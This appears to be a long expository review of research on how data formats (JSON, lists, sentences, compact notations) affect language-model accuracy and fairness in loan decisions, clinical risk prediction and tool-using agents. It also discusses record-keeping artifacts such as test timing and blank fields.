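In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) gave ten open models loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States in seven formats. Four were JSON, HTML, LaTeX and a plain list. The other three were closer to ordinary language. One was the usual sentence template, GReaT joined short clauses with commas ("age is 32, sex is female"), and LIFT described the applicant in a single natural sentence.

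The paper reports 614 applications from Ghana, 1,000 from Germany and 1,451 from the United States. It may have swapped the counts for Ghana and the United States, because its appendix lists 17 fields for Ghana and 13 for the United States, while its summary gives 13 and 18. Either way, the researchers tested on only a fifth of each dataset, or about 120 to 290 applicants per country.

The models predicted poorly and often approved or rejected everyone. With JSON and no examples, none of them beat logistic regression, a simple statistical method, on weighted F1 score, and on the German data none beat a rule that gives every applicant the same answer. A few combinations using other formats did slightly better than logistic regression, such as those with the GReaT format on the Ghanaian data and the list or sentence format on the German data.

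Adding labeled examples to the prompt raised F1 by between 4.9% and 59.6%, and most of the improvement came from the first two examples. Once examples were included, the differences between formats were modest. Similarly, in the earlier results for T0 and GPT-4o-mini, examples made the wording of a prompt less important.

The Ghanaian results need particular caution. The model has to judge whether the applicant is likely to repay, but the label records whether the bank granted the loan. One of the listed fields is the ratio of the amount granted to the amount requested, which would nearly reveal the label if the prompts included it. A format that made this field easier to read could raise the score without improving the model's judgment of credit risk.

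When Azime and colleagues estimated which parts of the text most influenced the models on the American data, the loan's ID number often ranked highest, though they call these experiments inconclusive. An ID number should have no bearing on whether someone repays, so a designer can leave it out of the template.

### Did format change the gap between men and women?

Azime and colleagues measured fairness in two ways. *Statistical parity* compares the share of men a model approves with the share of women it approves. *Equality of opportunity* makes the same comparison only among applicants whose true label is positive, such as those who repaid. A difference of zero means the model treats the two groups alike by that measure.

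They report that GReaT and LIFT gave higher F1 scores but also larger gaps between men and women. On the Ghanaian data, with eight examples in the prompt, the gap in equality of opportunity exceeded 0.10 for some formats. On the American data, a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions was fairer in some formats and more biased in others.

However, a model that approves everyone or rejects everyone has no gap on either measure. With JSON, LLaMA-3-8B scored 0.00 on both measures in all three countries, as would a model that always gave the same answer. If a different format led such a model to start distinguishing between applicants, its F1 could rise and a gap could appear at the same time. The gap would then reflect unequal treatment that the constant answers had hidden, rather than a working model becoming less fair.

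The test sets are also too small to measure these gaps well. Random guesses take no account of sex, yet a baseline that guessed at random had an equality-of-opportunity gap of 0.38 in Germany and 0.35 in the United States. The largest gap for any language model with JSON was 0.17, and a gap of that size can arise by chance alone. Format may well change how a model treats men and women, but these results aren't enough to establish by how much.

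### The same accuracy with different decisions

All these studies compare scores for groups of people. An invented example shows what such scores can miss. A bank uses a model to estimate the probability that each of ten applicants will repay, and approves a loan if the estimate is at least 0.50. The bank writes the applications first as lists and then as JSON.

| Applicant | Would repay? | List | JSON | Decision |
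|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.93 | 0.95 | approved both times |
| B | yes | 0.88 | 0.86 | approved both times |
| C | yes | 0.81 | 0.84 | approved both times |
| D | yes | 0.53 | 0.47 | approved only with the list |
| E | yes | 0.48 | 0.54 | approved only with JSON |
| F | no | 0.52 | 0.46 | approved only with the list |
| G | no | 0.47 | 0.51 | approved only with JSON |
| H | no | 0.55 | 0.58 | approved both times |
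| I | no | 0.22 | 0.19 | rejected both times |
| J | no | 0.12 | 0.15 | rejected both times |

The model is wrong about E, F and H with the list, and about D, G and H with JSON. Its accuracy is 70% in both formats, and it approves six loans each time. But four of the ten decisions change between formats, so the flip rate is 40%.

Let b be the number of people for whom only the list gives the right decision, c the number for whom only JSON does, and n the total. For yes-or-no decisions,

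difference in accuracy = (b − c) / n

flip rate = (b + c) / n.

Here b and c are both 2, so the difference in accuracy is zero and the flip rate is 4/10.

A real bank would have a smaller share of applicants this close to the cutoff. If 100 of its 1,000 applicants had probabilities like those of D to H, and the decision flipped for four in five of them, the overall flip rate would be 8%. Some of those flips could come from chance variation between runs.

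Applicant D would have repaid her loan. The bank approves it if her record is formatted as a list and refuses it if the record is in JSON. The bank's accuracy stays the same because Applicant E is refused with a list and approved with JSON, but that doesn't help D, who may now be unable to buy a car or keep her business open. Similarly, better care for another patient doesn't help the emergency patient, who may go to an ordinary ward if new hospital software exports her record as JSON and her predicted risk falls from 0.52 to 0.47.

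For the most part, borderline decisions are close to random anyway, and retraining the model could flip them as easily as changing the format. This is a good reason to have a person review cases near the cutoff. But the bank still owes D an explanation, and the file format is unrelated to her ability to repay.

### Research data and systems in use

None of these format comparisons tested a deployed system. Pator used synthetic patients, and Hegselmann, Wang and their colleagues used past hospital records. Kabir and Munira used data from a community survey, and used a second set of hospital records for other comparisons. Azime and colleagues used existing loan datasets.

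In *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction*, Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on key-value lists combined with doctors' notes. One task was to predict whether a transplanted kidney would fail within 360 days. On past records from 1,516 patients, the language models outperformed a system that doctors already use for this purpose. That system is a gradient boosting model, a conventional method for tabular data, so the comparison is between kinds of model, not between formats.

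These studies therefore can't show how many real patients or borrowers have received a different decision because of formatting. That number would depend on how often an institution changes its templates, where it sets its cutoffs, and how often staff overrule the model. Kabir and Munira say their approach needs testing on new patients before clinical use. Azime and colleagues advise lenders to keep a validated tabular model as a baseline, and to use language models only as decision support until they are both more accurate and fairer than that baseline.

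## Can a clinical model predict from record-keeping habits instead of the patient's condition?

Clinical models can predict from record-keeping habits. In two large studies, conventional models predicted death and other outcomes well from which tests and treatments doctors ordered, or when they ordered them, without any test results. Language models receive the same information as text, but there is less evidence that they rely on it. Relying on it isn't always a mistake, because a doctor's decision to order a test is often a reliable sign that something is wrong.

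### What care leaves behind in a record

Suppose our emergency patient stays in the hospital overnight. By morning her record will contain new measurements. It will also show when her tests were done, which fields the staff left blank, how long her notes are, and which headings and stock phrases the hospital's software uses. None of these details describes her body, but several depend on how worried the staff were, since a worried doctor orders more tests, repeats them sooner and writes more.

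Because these links depend on local habits, they can break suddenly. Suppose doctors order a lactate test for the 300 sickest-looking of every 1,000 emergency patients. Of those 300, 90 need intensive care, compared with 28 of the other 700. A model that checks only whether a lactate value is present would give the two groups risks of 30% and 4%, with an AUC of 0.76. If the hospital then starts testing everyone, the model will give all 1,000 patients a risk of 30%, even though they are no sicker than before. That amounts to predicting 300 cases when only 118 will occur, and the AUC falls to 0.5.

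New software can change the headings and stock phrases in patient records. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) warns that changes in templates, coding systems and medical practice can invalidate a model even if it did well in a hospital's internal tests.

### A normal result at four in the morning

The best-known evidence comes from *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018). The study covered 272 common laboratory tests and 669,452 patients who visited two Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005. The outcome was whether the hospitals' records listed the patient as alive three years after that year ended.

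The first analysis used only whether each patient had had a given test, not the result. After adjustment for age, sex and race, this was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included cholesterol tests, they were less likely to die, probably because doctors order such tests at routine checkups.

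The second experiment compared timing with results. For each kind of test, the researchers picked one of the patient's tests at random, along with the previous test of the same kind if there was one. One model used the two results, including whether the laboratory had flagged them as high or low. Another used the hour and day of each test and the time between them. Both also used age, sex and race. White blood cell counts show why timing can be so informative:

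| White cell count | Time of test | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| High | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | less than a day after the previous one | 78.9% |
| Low | at least a year after the previous one | 97.4% |
| High | at least a year after the previous one | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am did worse than patients with an abnormal count at 4 pm. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Being hospitalized accounted for some of the pattern, but not all of it.

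The researchers could make the full comparison for 210 tests. For 36 of them, neither timing nor results improved on predictions from age, sex and race. Timing predicted better than results for 118 of the remaining 174 (68%). For 127 tests, a model with both predicted better than a model with either one alone, so timing usually added information that the result didn't contain.

The 68% figure is limited evidence about complete records because each model used a single kind of test, and a white cell count alone describes little of a person's health. With all of a patient's results and diagnoses available, timing might add much less. The timing model also had the interval between tests, which was the best single predictor for 76 tests and had no real equivalent among the results. Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept the models simple to show how easily someone could misread such data. They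 also note that some measurements vary with the time of day for biological reasons.

### Orders without results

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), a later study, used data on far more of each patient's care. It trained neural networks on demographic details, admission details and first-day billing charges from 42.9 million stays at 973 hospitals. The charges list the tests, drugs and services each patient received, but not the test results. The table compares the networks' AUCs with those of published models that used full medical records.

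| Outcome | First-day charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The two sets of models use data from different hospitals and patients, so the gaps between their scores are only approximate. Still, a model can achieve most of the full-record performance without any laboratory values or vital signs. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues therefore propose the charge-based scores as a minimum that a model should exceed before anyone claims it can guide doctors' decisions about individual patients.

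Language models also receive cues about record-keeping habits. Hegselmann and colleagues gave their model lists of hospital events, and every entry was there because somebody ordered or recorded something. Their AUCs therefore can't show how much the model relied on patients' measurements and how much it relied on the staff's decisions to take them.

### Blank fields as evidence

Missing values are *informative* when knowing which ones are missing helps predict the outcome, even after accounting for the values that are present. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025, revised 2026), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, tested whether language models use this information. They gave four sizes of the Qwen3 model the records of 500 patients in a coronary care unit and asked for the probability that each patient would die there. A value counted as missing if nobody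 had measured it in the first 48 hours.

The researchers either left missing tests out of the prompt or wrote "Not measured". They also tried two versions with an added instruction. In one, they asked the model to consider why values were missing and whether their absence might be informative. In the other, they told the model that missing values reflect a clinician's decision that the patient is stable, and that it should treat them as a protective sign. The table shows the average log loss without any solved examples. Lower is better, and predicting 50% for every patient would score 0.69.

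| Prompt | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tests left out | 1.07 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| "Not measured" | 1.05 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Asked to consider why | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Told that blanks mean stability | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

The blanks contained useful information. Adding indicators of which tests were missing lowered the log loss of logistic regression trained on this kind of data from 0.58 to 0.52. But writing "Not measured" barely changed the language models' averages, though it moved the estimates for individual patients, some towards the right answer and others away from it. Asking the models to interpret the blanks made the two largest worse, and Kobayashi and colleagues found that larger models tended to raise their risk estimates in response.

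Telling the models what the blanks meant helped all four. However, that instruction also encourages lower estimates in general, which would help any model that overestimates risk, whether or not it uses the blanks. The patients whose predictions improved tended to be those for whom the indicators had improved logistic regression, which is some evidence against this explanation. An instruction to lower all estimates, with no mention of missing values, would be a useful control.

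Labeled examples could also teach the models what a blank meant in this unit. With 50 solved cases in the prompt, writing "Not measured" worked better than leaving the tests out for three of the four models. The difference was largest for the smallest model, at 0.60 compared with 0.84. So a model that benefits little from blanks in a zero-shot prompt may start using them once it has local data.

The habits a model learns from one setting may not apply in another. Our patient's lactate is missing, but she has only just arrived, so perhaps nobody has had time to order the test. If the model has learned that a missing lactate suggests lower risk after 48 hours in a coronary care unit, applying that rule here would lower her predicted risk for no good reason.

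### Headings, separators and stock phrases

Unlike a decision to order a test, the layout of a note often doesn't involve the patient. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, August 2026) proposes a way to stop models from using *documentation artifacts*, such as note templates, section headers, separators and repeated boilerplate. Specific examples include line breaks, semicolons between list items, "yes/no" tick boxes, and the placeholders that replace names and dates when a hospital anonymizes its notes.

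The researchers fine-tuned two medical language models on hospital discharge notes to predict death within 30 days of discharge. Such a model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and any one concept is usually spread over many positions in the list. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a sum of a few patterns, called *features*, from a large fixed set. In the main experiments, the set had at least 8,192 features, and typically 64 were active for any one token.

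To find out what a feature responded to, Mu and Chen showed a Gemini model the ten passages that activated it most strongly. The Gemini model described the feature and judged whether it had anything to do with mortality. A feature went on the list of artifacts only if three separate runs all classed it as formatting or anonymization and as unrelated to mortality. During fine-tuning, Mu and Chen then subtracted the listed features from the representation of every token:

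h′ = h − Σ zⱼdⱼ

Here h is the token's original list of numbers, zⱼ is how strongly artifact feature j is active, and dⱼ is the pattern that the feature adds. The later layers of the model trained on h′, so they had to predict without those patterns.

The effect on accuracy was small and uneven. Across eight comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning, AUC changed by between −0.003 and +0.026, and the improvement was statistically significant in four. F1 rose in all eight at a probability cutoff of 0.5, but none of the F1 improvements was significant when Mu and Chen chose the best cutoff for each model on separate data. *Calibration*, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual death rates, improved more clearly, in seven of the eight comparisons. Mu and Chen trained each model only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

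There is little evidence on robustness. Mu and Chen also tested the models on 42,548 older notes with different templates and software. Suppression raised AUC in every comparison for one of the two language models, but in only two of six for the other. The older notes come from the same hospital, and the autoencoders had already trained on notes from that collection. Mu and Chen say this is not a test of distribution shift, so nobody yet knows whether the method helps at another hospital.

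The study mostly assumes that ordinary clinical models rely on artifacts. Its most direct evidence is an experiment in which Mu and Chen blocked equal numbers of artifact features and mortality-related features. Blocking the artifact features raised the scores, and blocking the mortality-related features lowered them, so the artifact features do affect predictions. But a shortcut like the curly bracket that separated patients from two hospitals would still work on test notes from the same source, so blocking it should lower the score there. The higher score suggests that these features mainly added noise.

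The labels are also uncertain because no clinician checked them. The Gemini model described one influential feature as clinical, but its example is the phrase "major surgical or invasive procedure" followed by a colon, which looks like a form heading. A more direct test would change the headings and separators in a set of notes, keep every medical fact the same, and count how many predictions change.

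### Long records

If a hospital made it easier to copy old text into new notes, healthy patients' records would grow too, and record length would become a weaker cue to illness. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) describes a method for removing templated and copied text. Removing a substantial amount of this text changed the accuracy of outcome predictions only slightly, which suggests that it gave models little information they couldn't get from the rest. The paper argues that models learn associations from such text that fail at other hospitals, but leaves testing this to future work.

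Software that writes notes could make them even longer. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) cites an earlier finding that bloated notes make the data differ from a model's training data and reduce its accuracy, though that finding concerned notes written by people.

In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) asked language models 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients who had been screened or treated for breast cancer. They divided the results into quarters by record length, and the table shows the percentage of correct answers in each.

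| Model | Shortest quarter | Longest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 96.3 | 94.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.4 | 93.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 96.9 | 91.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.3 | 40.6 |
| Llama-Poro-2-70B | 92.6 | 6.2 |

Scores in the last row collapsed because the longest records exceeded the model's input limit. The better models lost only a few points. With about 416 questions in each quarter, even Llama-3.1-70B's drop of 2.6 points could be due to chance.

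Saukkoriipi and colleagues warn that the quarters also contained different patients and different mixes of questions, so length alone may not have caused the declines. A woman with a 20-year history of cancer has a longer record, but questions about her treatment are also harder to answer. The study's questions asked for facts such as the year of diagnosis, so the results also can't show whether a longer record would make a model more likely to predict a worse outcome.

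### When is a habit good evidence?

Agniel and colleagues argue that these traces carry information and that researchers should include it explicitly in their models. A test at 4 am reflects a doctor's experience and examination of the patient, much of which appears nowhere else in the record.

The strongest support for this view comes from a warning system called CONCERN, though the evidence doesn't involve language models. CONCERN calculates hourly risk scores partly from how often and when nurses assess a patient, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. In a randomized trial in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, summarized by NEJM Journal Watch, in-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The trial didn't compare CONCERN with an equally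 good system based on vital signs, but it does show that a model can help patients by drawing on staff habits.

CONCERN works by passing a nurse's worry on to colleagues who may not know about it. Such a cue is much less useful to the person who produced it. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of sepsis and orders a lactate test. A model has learned that patients with this order have three times the usual odds of sepsis, so it raises an alert. If the doctor treats the alert as a second opinion and triples her own odds, her estimate rises from 20% to 43%, although the model has given her no new information. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a related problem, in which the test comes back normal and the doctor rules out the disease, but the model still reports a high risk because she ordered the test. They see fewer problems with using such predictions to plan staffing and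 beds, where the aim is to forecast demand rather than advise the doctor.

Even a sound cue is predictive only while the record-keeping habit behind it continues. The lactate model in the earlier example relied on clinicians' judgment about whom to test, and it lost that information when the hospital began testing everyone. A hospital that relies on such cues has to check its model whenever ordering rules or software change, and may have to retrain it.

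There is no similar justification for using semicolons or section headings as predictors when they only reflect which software produced the note. No one chose them because of the patient's condition, so a model that uses them instead of the medical content is using a format shortcut.

Blank fields are harder to classify because the record often doesn't give the reason for them. Some patients miss tests because they have trouble getting care. Agniel and colleagues cite research showing that cancer patients who live far from treatment centers get less screening and have worse outcomes. A model that treats every missing test as reassuring would underestimate the risk for these patients.

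## How does the format of tool output affect an agent's work?

Long tool output makes agents less accurate. Strong models do about equally well on average with familiar notations such as JSON and YAML. Unfamiliar compact notations have hurt performance more, especially when models had to write them as well as read them. Most of this evidence is about models failing to read or write a format, and little of it shows that they use the format as a cue.

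### The tool loop

An *agent* is a language model that works towards a goal by calling *tools*, which are programs that do jobs such as searching a database or sending an email. Suppose a hospital gives an agent a tool for looking up blood tests. Structured text appears at three points in the agent's work.

Before the work starts, the agent receives a *tool specification*, which describes the tool's name, purpose and arguments:

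```
{"name": "get_labs", "description": "Returns a patient's latest blood tests", "parameters": {"patient_id": "string"}}
```

To use the tool, the model writes a *tool call*:

```
{"name": "get_labs", "arguments": {"patient_id": "4471"}}
```

Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the *tool output* to the text that the model can use:

```
{"patient_id": "4471", "results": [{"test": "lactate", "value": 4.1, "time": "06:10"}]}
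```

The model then answers or makes another call. Earlier outputs usually stay in the prompt, so it gets longer with each step.

*Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) points out that model providers' standard interfaces insert the tool specifications into the prompt and accept tool calls only as JSON. A designer who uses these interfaces mainly controls the format of the tool output.

### Long responses

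In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) tested only the last of these steps. They collected real JSON responses from six online services, covering hotels, car rentals, flight seats, company filings and shoes, and used 50 templates to write 1,298 questions about them. The average response ranged from 24,000 characters for car rentals to 74,000 for filings. They tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

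To test the effect of length, the researchers combined records into responses of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. Accuracy generally fell as the responses grew, by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral-large. A longer response also contains more records that a model can confuse with the right one, so length may not explain the whole drop.

They then kept the response at 80,000 tokens and placed the record containing the answer at eight positions. Like reordering the rows of a table, this doesn't change the meaning. Models tended to do better when the record was near the end, as they did when looking for errors in tables. Accuracy varied with position by 5% for GPT-4o and 75% for Mistral-large.

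Position seems to matter less in short lists. In *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026), five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, read a description of a software bug and chose the relevant file from a list of up to 50. A better sorting method put the right file first in about 70% of lists instead of 50%, but no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.8 points, and the changes went in both directions. With only 100 tasks, the test could have missed a small effect.

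Whether the list included the right file at all mattered more. In the logs Petrova and colleagues studied, agents never asked for the next part of a response that was too long to show at once, but this finding did not hold in two other collections of logs.

More recent benchmarks also find that long output is a problem. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), accuracy fell quickly as the description of the agent's environment grew, even for models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In longer settings, these frontier models were two to three times as accurate as open ones. *AgentLongBench* (2026) found that agents did worse when the answer was inside dense tool logs, even at the same total length. In *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), 15% to 35% of runs included an overlong tool output, depending on the model, and most models succeeded less often in those runs. This last comparison is weaker evidence because tasks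 that produce long outputs may be harder in other ways.

### Reading the data or writing code to parse it

A model can answer a question about a JSON response by reading it directly or by writing a short program that extracts the answer. Kate and colleagues compared the two methods on three kinds of question. *Extractive* questions ask for one value, such as the size of a room. *Filtering* questions ask for every entry that meets a condition, such as all hotels with free parking. *Aggregation* questions combine several entries, for example by counting them. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for five of the models.

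| Model | Extractive, reading | Extractive, code | Filtering, reading | Filtering, code | Aggregation, reading | Aggregation, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 73 | 44 | 64 | 46 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95 | 65 | 42 | 50 | 60 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87 | 85 | 42 | 61 | 53 | 79 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 90 | 81 | 32 | 64 | 61 | 84 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 31 | 78 | 0 | 60 | 58 | 89 |

For 10 of the 15 models, reading the tool output directly worked better than writing code to process it when the question was extractive. Code worked better on filtering for 14 models and on aggregation for 13, probably because a program can reliably compare 200 prices, while writing one to find a single value only adds chances to make a mistake. Some programs failed because they were written for the wrong data type. One service, for instance, stored prices as text beginning with "USD". Adding a *schema*,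 a description of the response's fields and their types, helped nearly every model write better code.

GPT-oss-120b's zero on the filtering questions probably doesn't mean that it understood none of them. Exact matching marks an answer wrong if the model adds an explanation, and the researchers capped answers at 1,000 tokens, which a reasoning model can use up before it finishes.

Reasoning also reduces the advantage of code. When Kate and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, reading the response directly beat writing code for 8 of the 15 models on filtering and for 10 on aggregation. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the table may overstate how much a designer would gain from code today. With code, though, a long response still doesn't have to go into the prompt in full. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) includes a component that has the model write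 a parser and passes on only the extracted answer.

Some of the mistakes came from misreading the structure. In one example, a traveller flies from Munich to Helsinki and on to Stockholm, and the question asks where the first flight lands. The JSON has an "arrivalAirport" field for the whole trip, which contains Stockholm, and another inside each flight. The model answered Stockholm instead of Helsinki. In other cases, a response had several fields with similar names, such as "name", "room_name" and "name_without_policy", and the model chose the wrong one.

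To see how much a simpler response would help, the researchers removed everything that the correct program didn't need. This cut the average response from about 61,000 characters to 5,000 and raised accuracy by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model. They attribute the gain to simpler structure, but in a separate analysis of Claude Sonnet 4 they found no clear relationship between accuracy and how deeply the answer was nested, which suggests that length was a large part of the problem. This exact method wouldn't work in practice because it requires knowing in advance how to find the answer.

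### A report in a file

Many agent systems save long outputs to files, and the agent opens the parts it needs. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, using 158 multiple-choice questions about the results of a program that simulates water chemistry. The agent received the program's report either directly in the prompt or as a file with a table of contents.

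Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 didn't open the report file in 42 to 60% of runs, and usually answered from a second file that they had asked the simulator to produce. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the report in about 10%. An earlier test, *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), had found that the file version lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by 7.5 to 9.5 points. That drop could reflect unopened reports as well as trouble finding information in them.

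The report and the agent's own file gave the same result to different numbers of digits. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's file gave 2.75065. The correct option was 2.751, but GPT-5.1 cut 2.75065 off after three decimal places and chose 2.750. When cutting and rounding led to different options, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong one in 26 of 35 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1 of 35.

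The researchers also reran the agents' simulations to check whether the agents had computed the right value, seen it, and used it. When the report came as a file instead of in the prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 computed the right value about as often, but they saw it less often, and when they did see it, they used it less often. To rule out differences in the simulations, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2 just after a simulation and continued the same run with the report delivered each way. Its accuracy was 71.2% with the report in the prompt and 61.8% with the file.

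When the agents were told to answer from the report, they used the correct value about 99% of the time when they saw it, while telling them to round correctly didn't help. The instruction to answer from the report also raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 73.4% to 81.6%, although the problem hadn't been visible in that model's average, which was unchanged with the file version. The questions were unusually sensitive to the last digit, so the loss of accuracy in other work could be much smaller.

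### Familiar notations

*Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) is the largest comparison of notations for agents, with 9,649 runs on 11 models. The main task was to write database queries for a retail company. The agents had to look up the tables' names and relationships in files written in YAML, Markdown, JSON or TOON, a newer notation designed to use few tokens.

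Average accuracy was 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown, and 72.3% with both JSON and TOON. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.484), meaning that gaps at least this large would appear about half the time if the four formats were equally good, though this doesn't prove that they are. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst formats.

| Group | Gap between best and worst format, in points |
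|---|---|
| Frontier | GPT-5.2: 1.8; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 5.1; Claude Opus 4.5: 5.4 |
| Cheaper models from the same companies | GPT-5 mini: 1.6; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 5.1; Claude Haiku 4.5: 12.2 |
| Open models | Qwen3-32B: 9.8; DeepSeek-V3.2: 10.2; Kimi K2: 11.1; Llama 4 Scout: 13.2; Llama 4 Maverick: 20.1 |

McMillan reports gaps of 1.6 to 5.4 points for frontier models and 9.8 to 20.1 points for open models. The frontier range includes two of the cheaper models but leaves out Claude Haiku 4.5, whose gap is as large as those of several open models.

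Chance would produce some of these gaps. With about 100 queries per format, a model that is right 80% of the time in all four formats would show an average gap of about 8 points between its best and worst scores, if its results in each format were independent. Every format used the same queries, so the results weren't fully independent and the gap due to chance should be smaller. The frontier models' gaps are still weak evidence of any format effect. Llama 4 Maverick's gap is harder to attribute to chance, because it scored 71% with Markdown and 51% with JSON.

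Agents used 38% more tokens on average with TOON files than with YAML files, even though the TOON files were about 25% smaller. One reason was that TOON was unfamiliar, so agents searched the files for patterns from notations they knew, such as SQL's "CREATE TABLE", and found nothing. In the worst case, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 16 searches to find something that took 3 in YAML. Claude Opus 4.5 never needed more than 4 tool calls on schemas of that size. McMillan deliberately gave the agents no advice on searching TOON, and a few examples might have prevented much of this.

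*Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) found no effect of presentation when the content stayed the same. The paper's method shows agents records of what their tools return. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 3.6 points more accurate when shown these records than when shown the same calls without their results. Replacing the raw records with faithful summaries or usage instructions of the same length changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points, with a margin of error of 2 to 3 points.

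### Compact notations

Kutschka and Geiger tested two notations that save tokens by writing repeated field names only once. Here are two blood tests in JSON, in TOON, and in TRON, which defines a named pattern once and then fills it in:

```
[{"test": "lactate", "value": 4.1}, {"test": "creatinine", "value": 2.6}]
```

```
[2]{test,value}:
  lactate,4.1
  creatinine,2.6
```

```
class A: test,value

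[A("lactate",4.1),A("creatinine",2.6)]
```

The experiments used four agent benchmarks and four open models, one of them both with and without reasoning. In the *input-only* condition, specifications and tool outputs were in the new notation, but the model wrote its calls in JSON. In the *full* condition, the model also had to write its calls in the new notation. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-32B completed correctly with reasoning, and the change in tokens compared with JSON.

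| Benchmark | JSON | TOON, input only | TRON, input only | TOON, full | TRON, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 93.0 | 90.2 | 66.3 | 57.7 | 52.2 |
| MCPToolBench++ | 30.7 | 31.9 | 27.5 | 16.4 | 25.8 |
| MCP-Universe | 5.7 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| StableToolBench | 32.4 | 27.9 | 30.0 | 24.2 | 19.1 |
| Average | 40.5 | 39.6 | 33.1 | 24.9 | 26.3 |
| Average change in tokens | | −2% | 0% | +8% | +11% |

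Qwen3-32B could read TOON about as well as JSON, but it did much worse when it had to write either of the new notations, TOON or TRON. Without reasoning, it also had trouble reading TOON. Across all five configurations, reading TOON lowered average accuracy by 1 to 9 points, while reading TRON changed it by anywhere from a 3-point gain to a 14-point loss.

Part of the accuracy lost in writing tool calls came from tasks that require several calls at once, such as requesting blood tests for five patients in one message. On these tasks in BFCL, accuracy fell to nearly zero for most combinations of model and notation. Kutschka and Geiger attribute this to the models having seen tool calls mostly in JSON during training. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) also found that format had large effects on models not specifically trained on a tool protocol.

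A mistake in a tool call can also add steps. If the model leaves out a bracket, the software can't parse the call and the tool doesn't run. The model then has to try again, and both the failed attempt and the new reasoning lengthen the prompt. On MCP-Universe, Qwen3-32B with reasoning used 41% more tokens when it wrote its calls in TOON, a format designed to save tokens.

Kutschka and Geiger report token savings of up to 27% for TRON and 18% for TOON in the input-only condition, and call TRON a drop-in replacement for JSON. Their results support this less well than those maximums suggest. Both maximums come from Qwen3-32B without reasoning, and mostly from the BFCL benchmark, where the model used 60% fewer tokens with TRON but its accuracy fell from 93.3% to 49.6%. The other four configurations used more tokens with TRON on BFCL. The large saving therefore probably came from the model writing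 less as it failed, not from a more compact prompt.

The experiments included no frontier models, which may handle new notations better. They also changed specifications and tool outputs together, so the results don't show which was harder to read.

Converting from one notation to another can also lose information. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a group of open models, rewrote JSON specifications in a shorter form, but early versions of their software left out or distorted some details. Fixing these errors raised accuracy on BFCL's single-turn tasks from 74.65% to 76.98% in one evaluation. If they hadn't checked the converted text, they could have mistaken the effect of these errors for an effect of the notation itself.

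### Writing calls as code

Programming languages are a more familiar alternative to JSON for tool calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared calls written as JSON with calls written as Python scripts, using 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. Eleven of the models did at least as well with Python. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 72.2% with JSON to 82.8% with Python, while GPT-4o's fell from 81.9% to 55.0%.

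GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models often wrote the two characters "\n" where the script needed an actual new line, so any script longer than one line failed. These models may have chosen the right tool and arguments but couldn't write the call correctly. The tools in this test returned only the arguments they received, so the test didn't measure how well the models read real data.

### How small errors add up

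Suppose the hospital's agent misreads yesterday's lactate value as today's. It may then look up the wrong treatment guideline and draft an order based on it, and the result will be wrong even if the agent makes no other mistakes.

If a task has n steps, each step has a probability e of a fatal error, and errors at different steps are independent, the probability of finishing without one is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

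The table shows what happens if a worse format raises the error rate from 1% to 2% per step.

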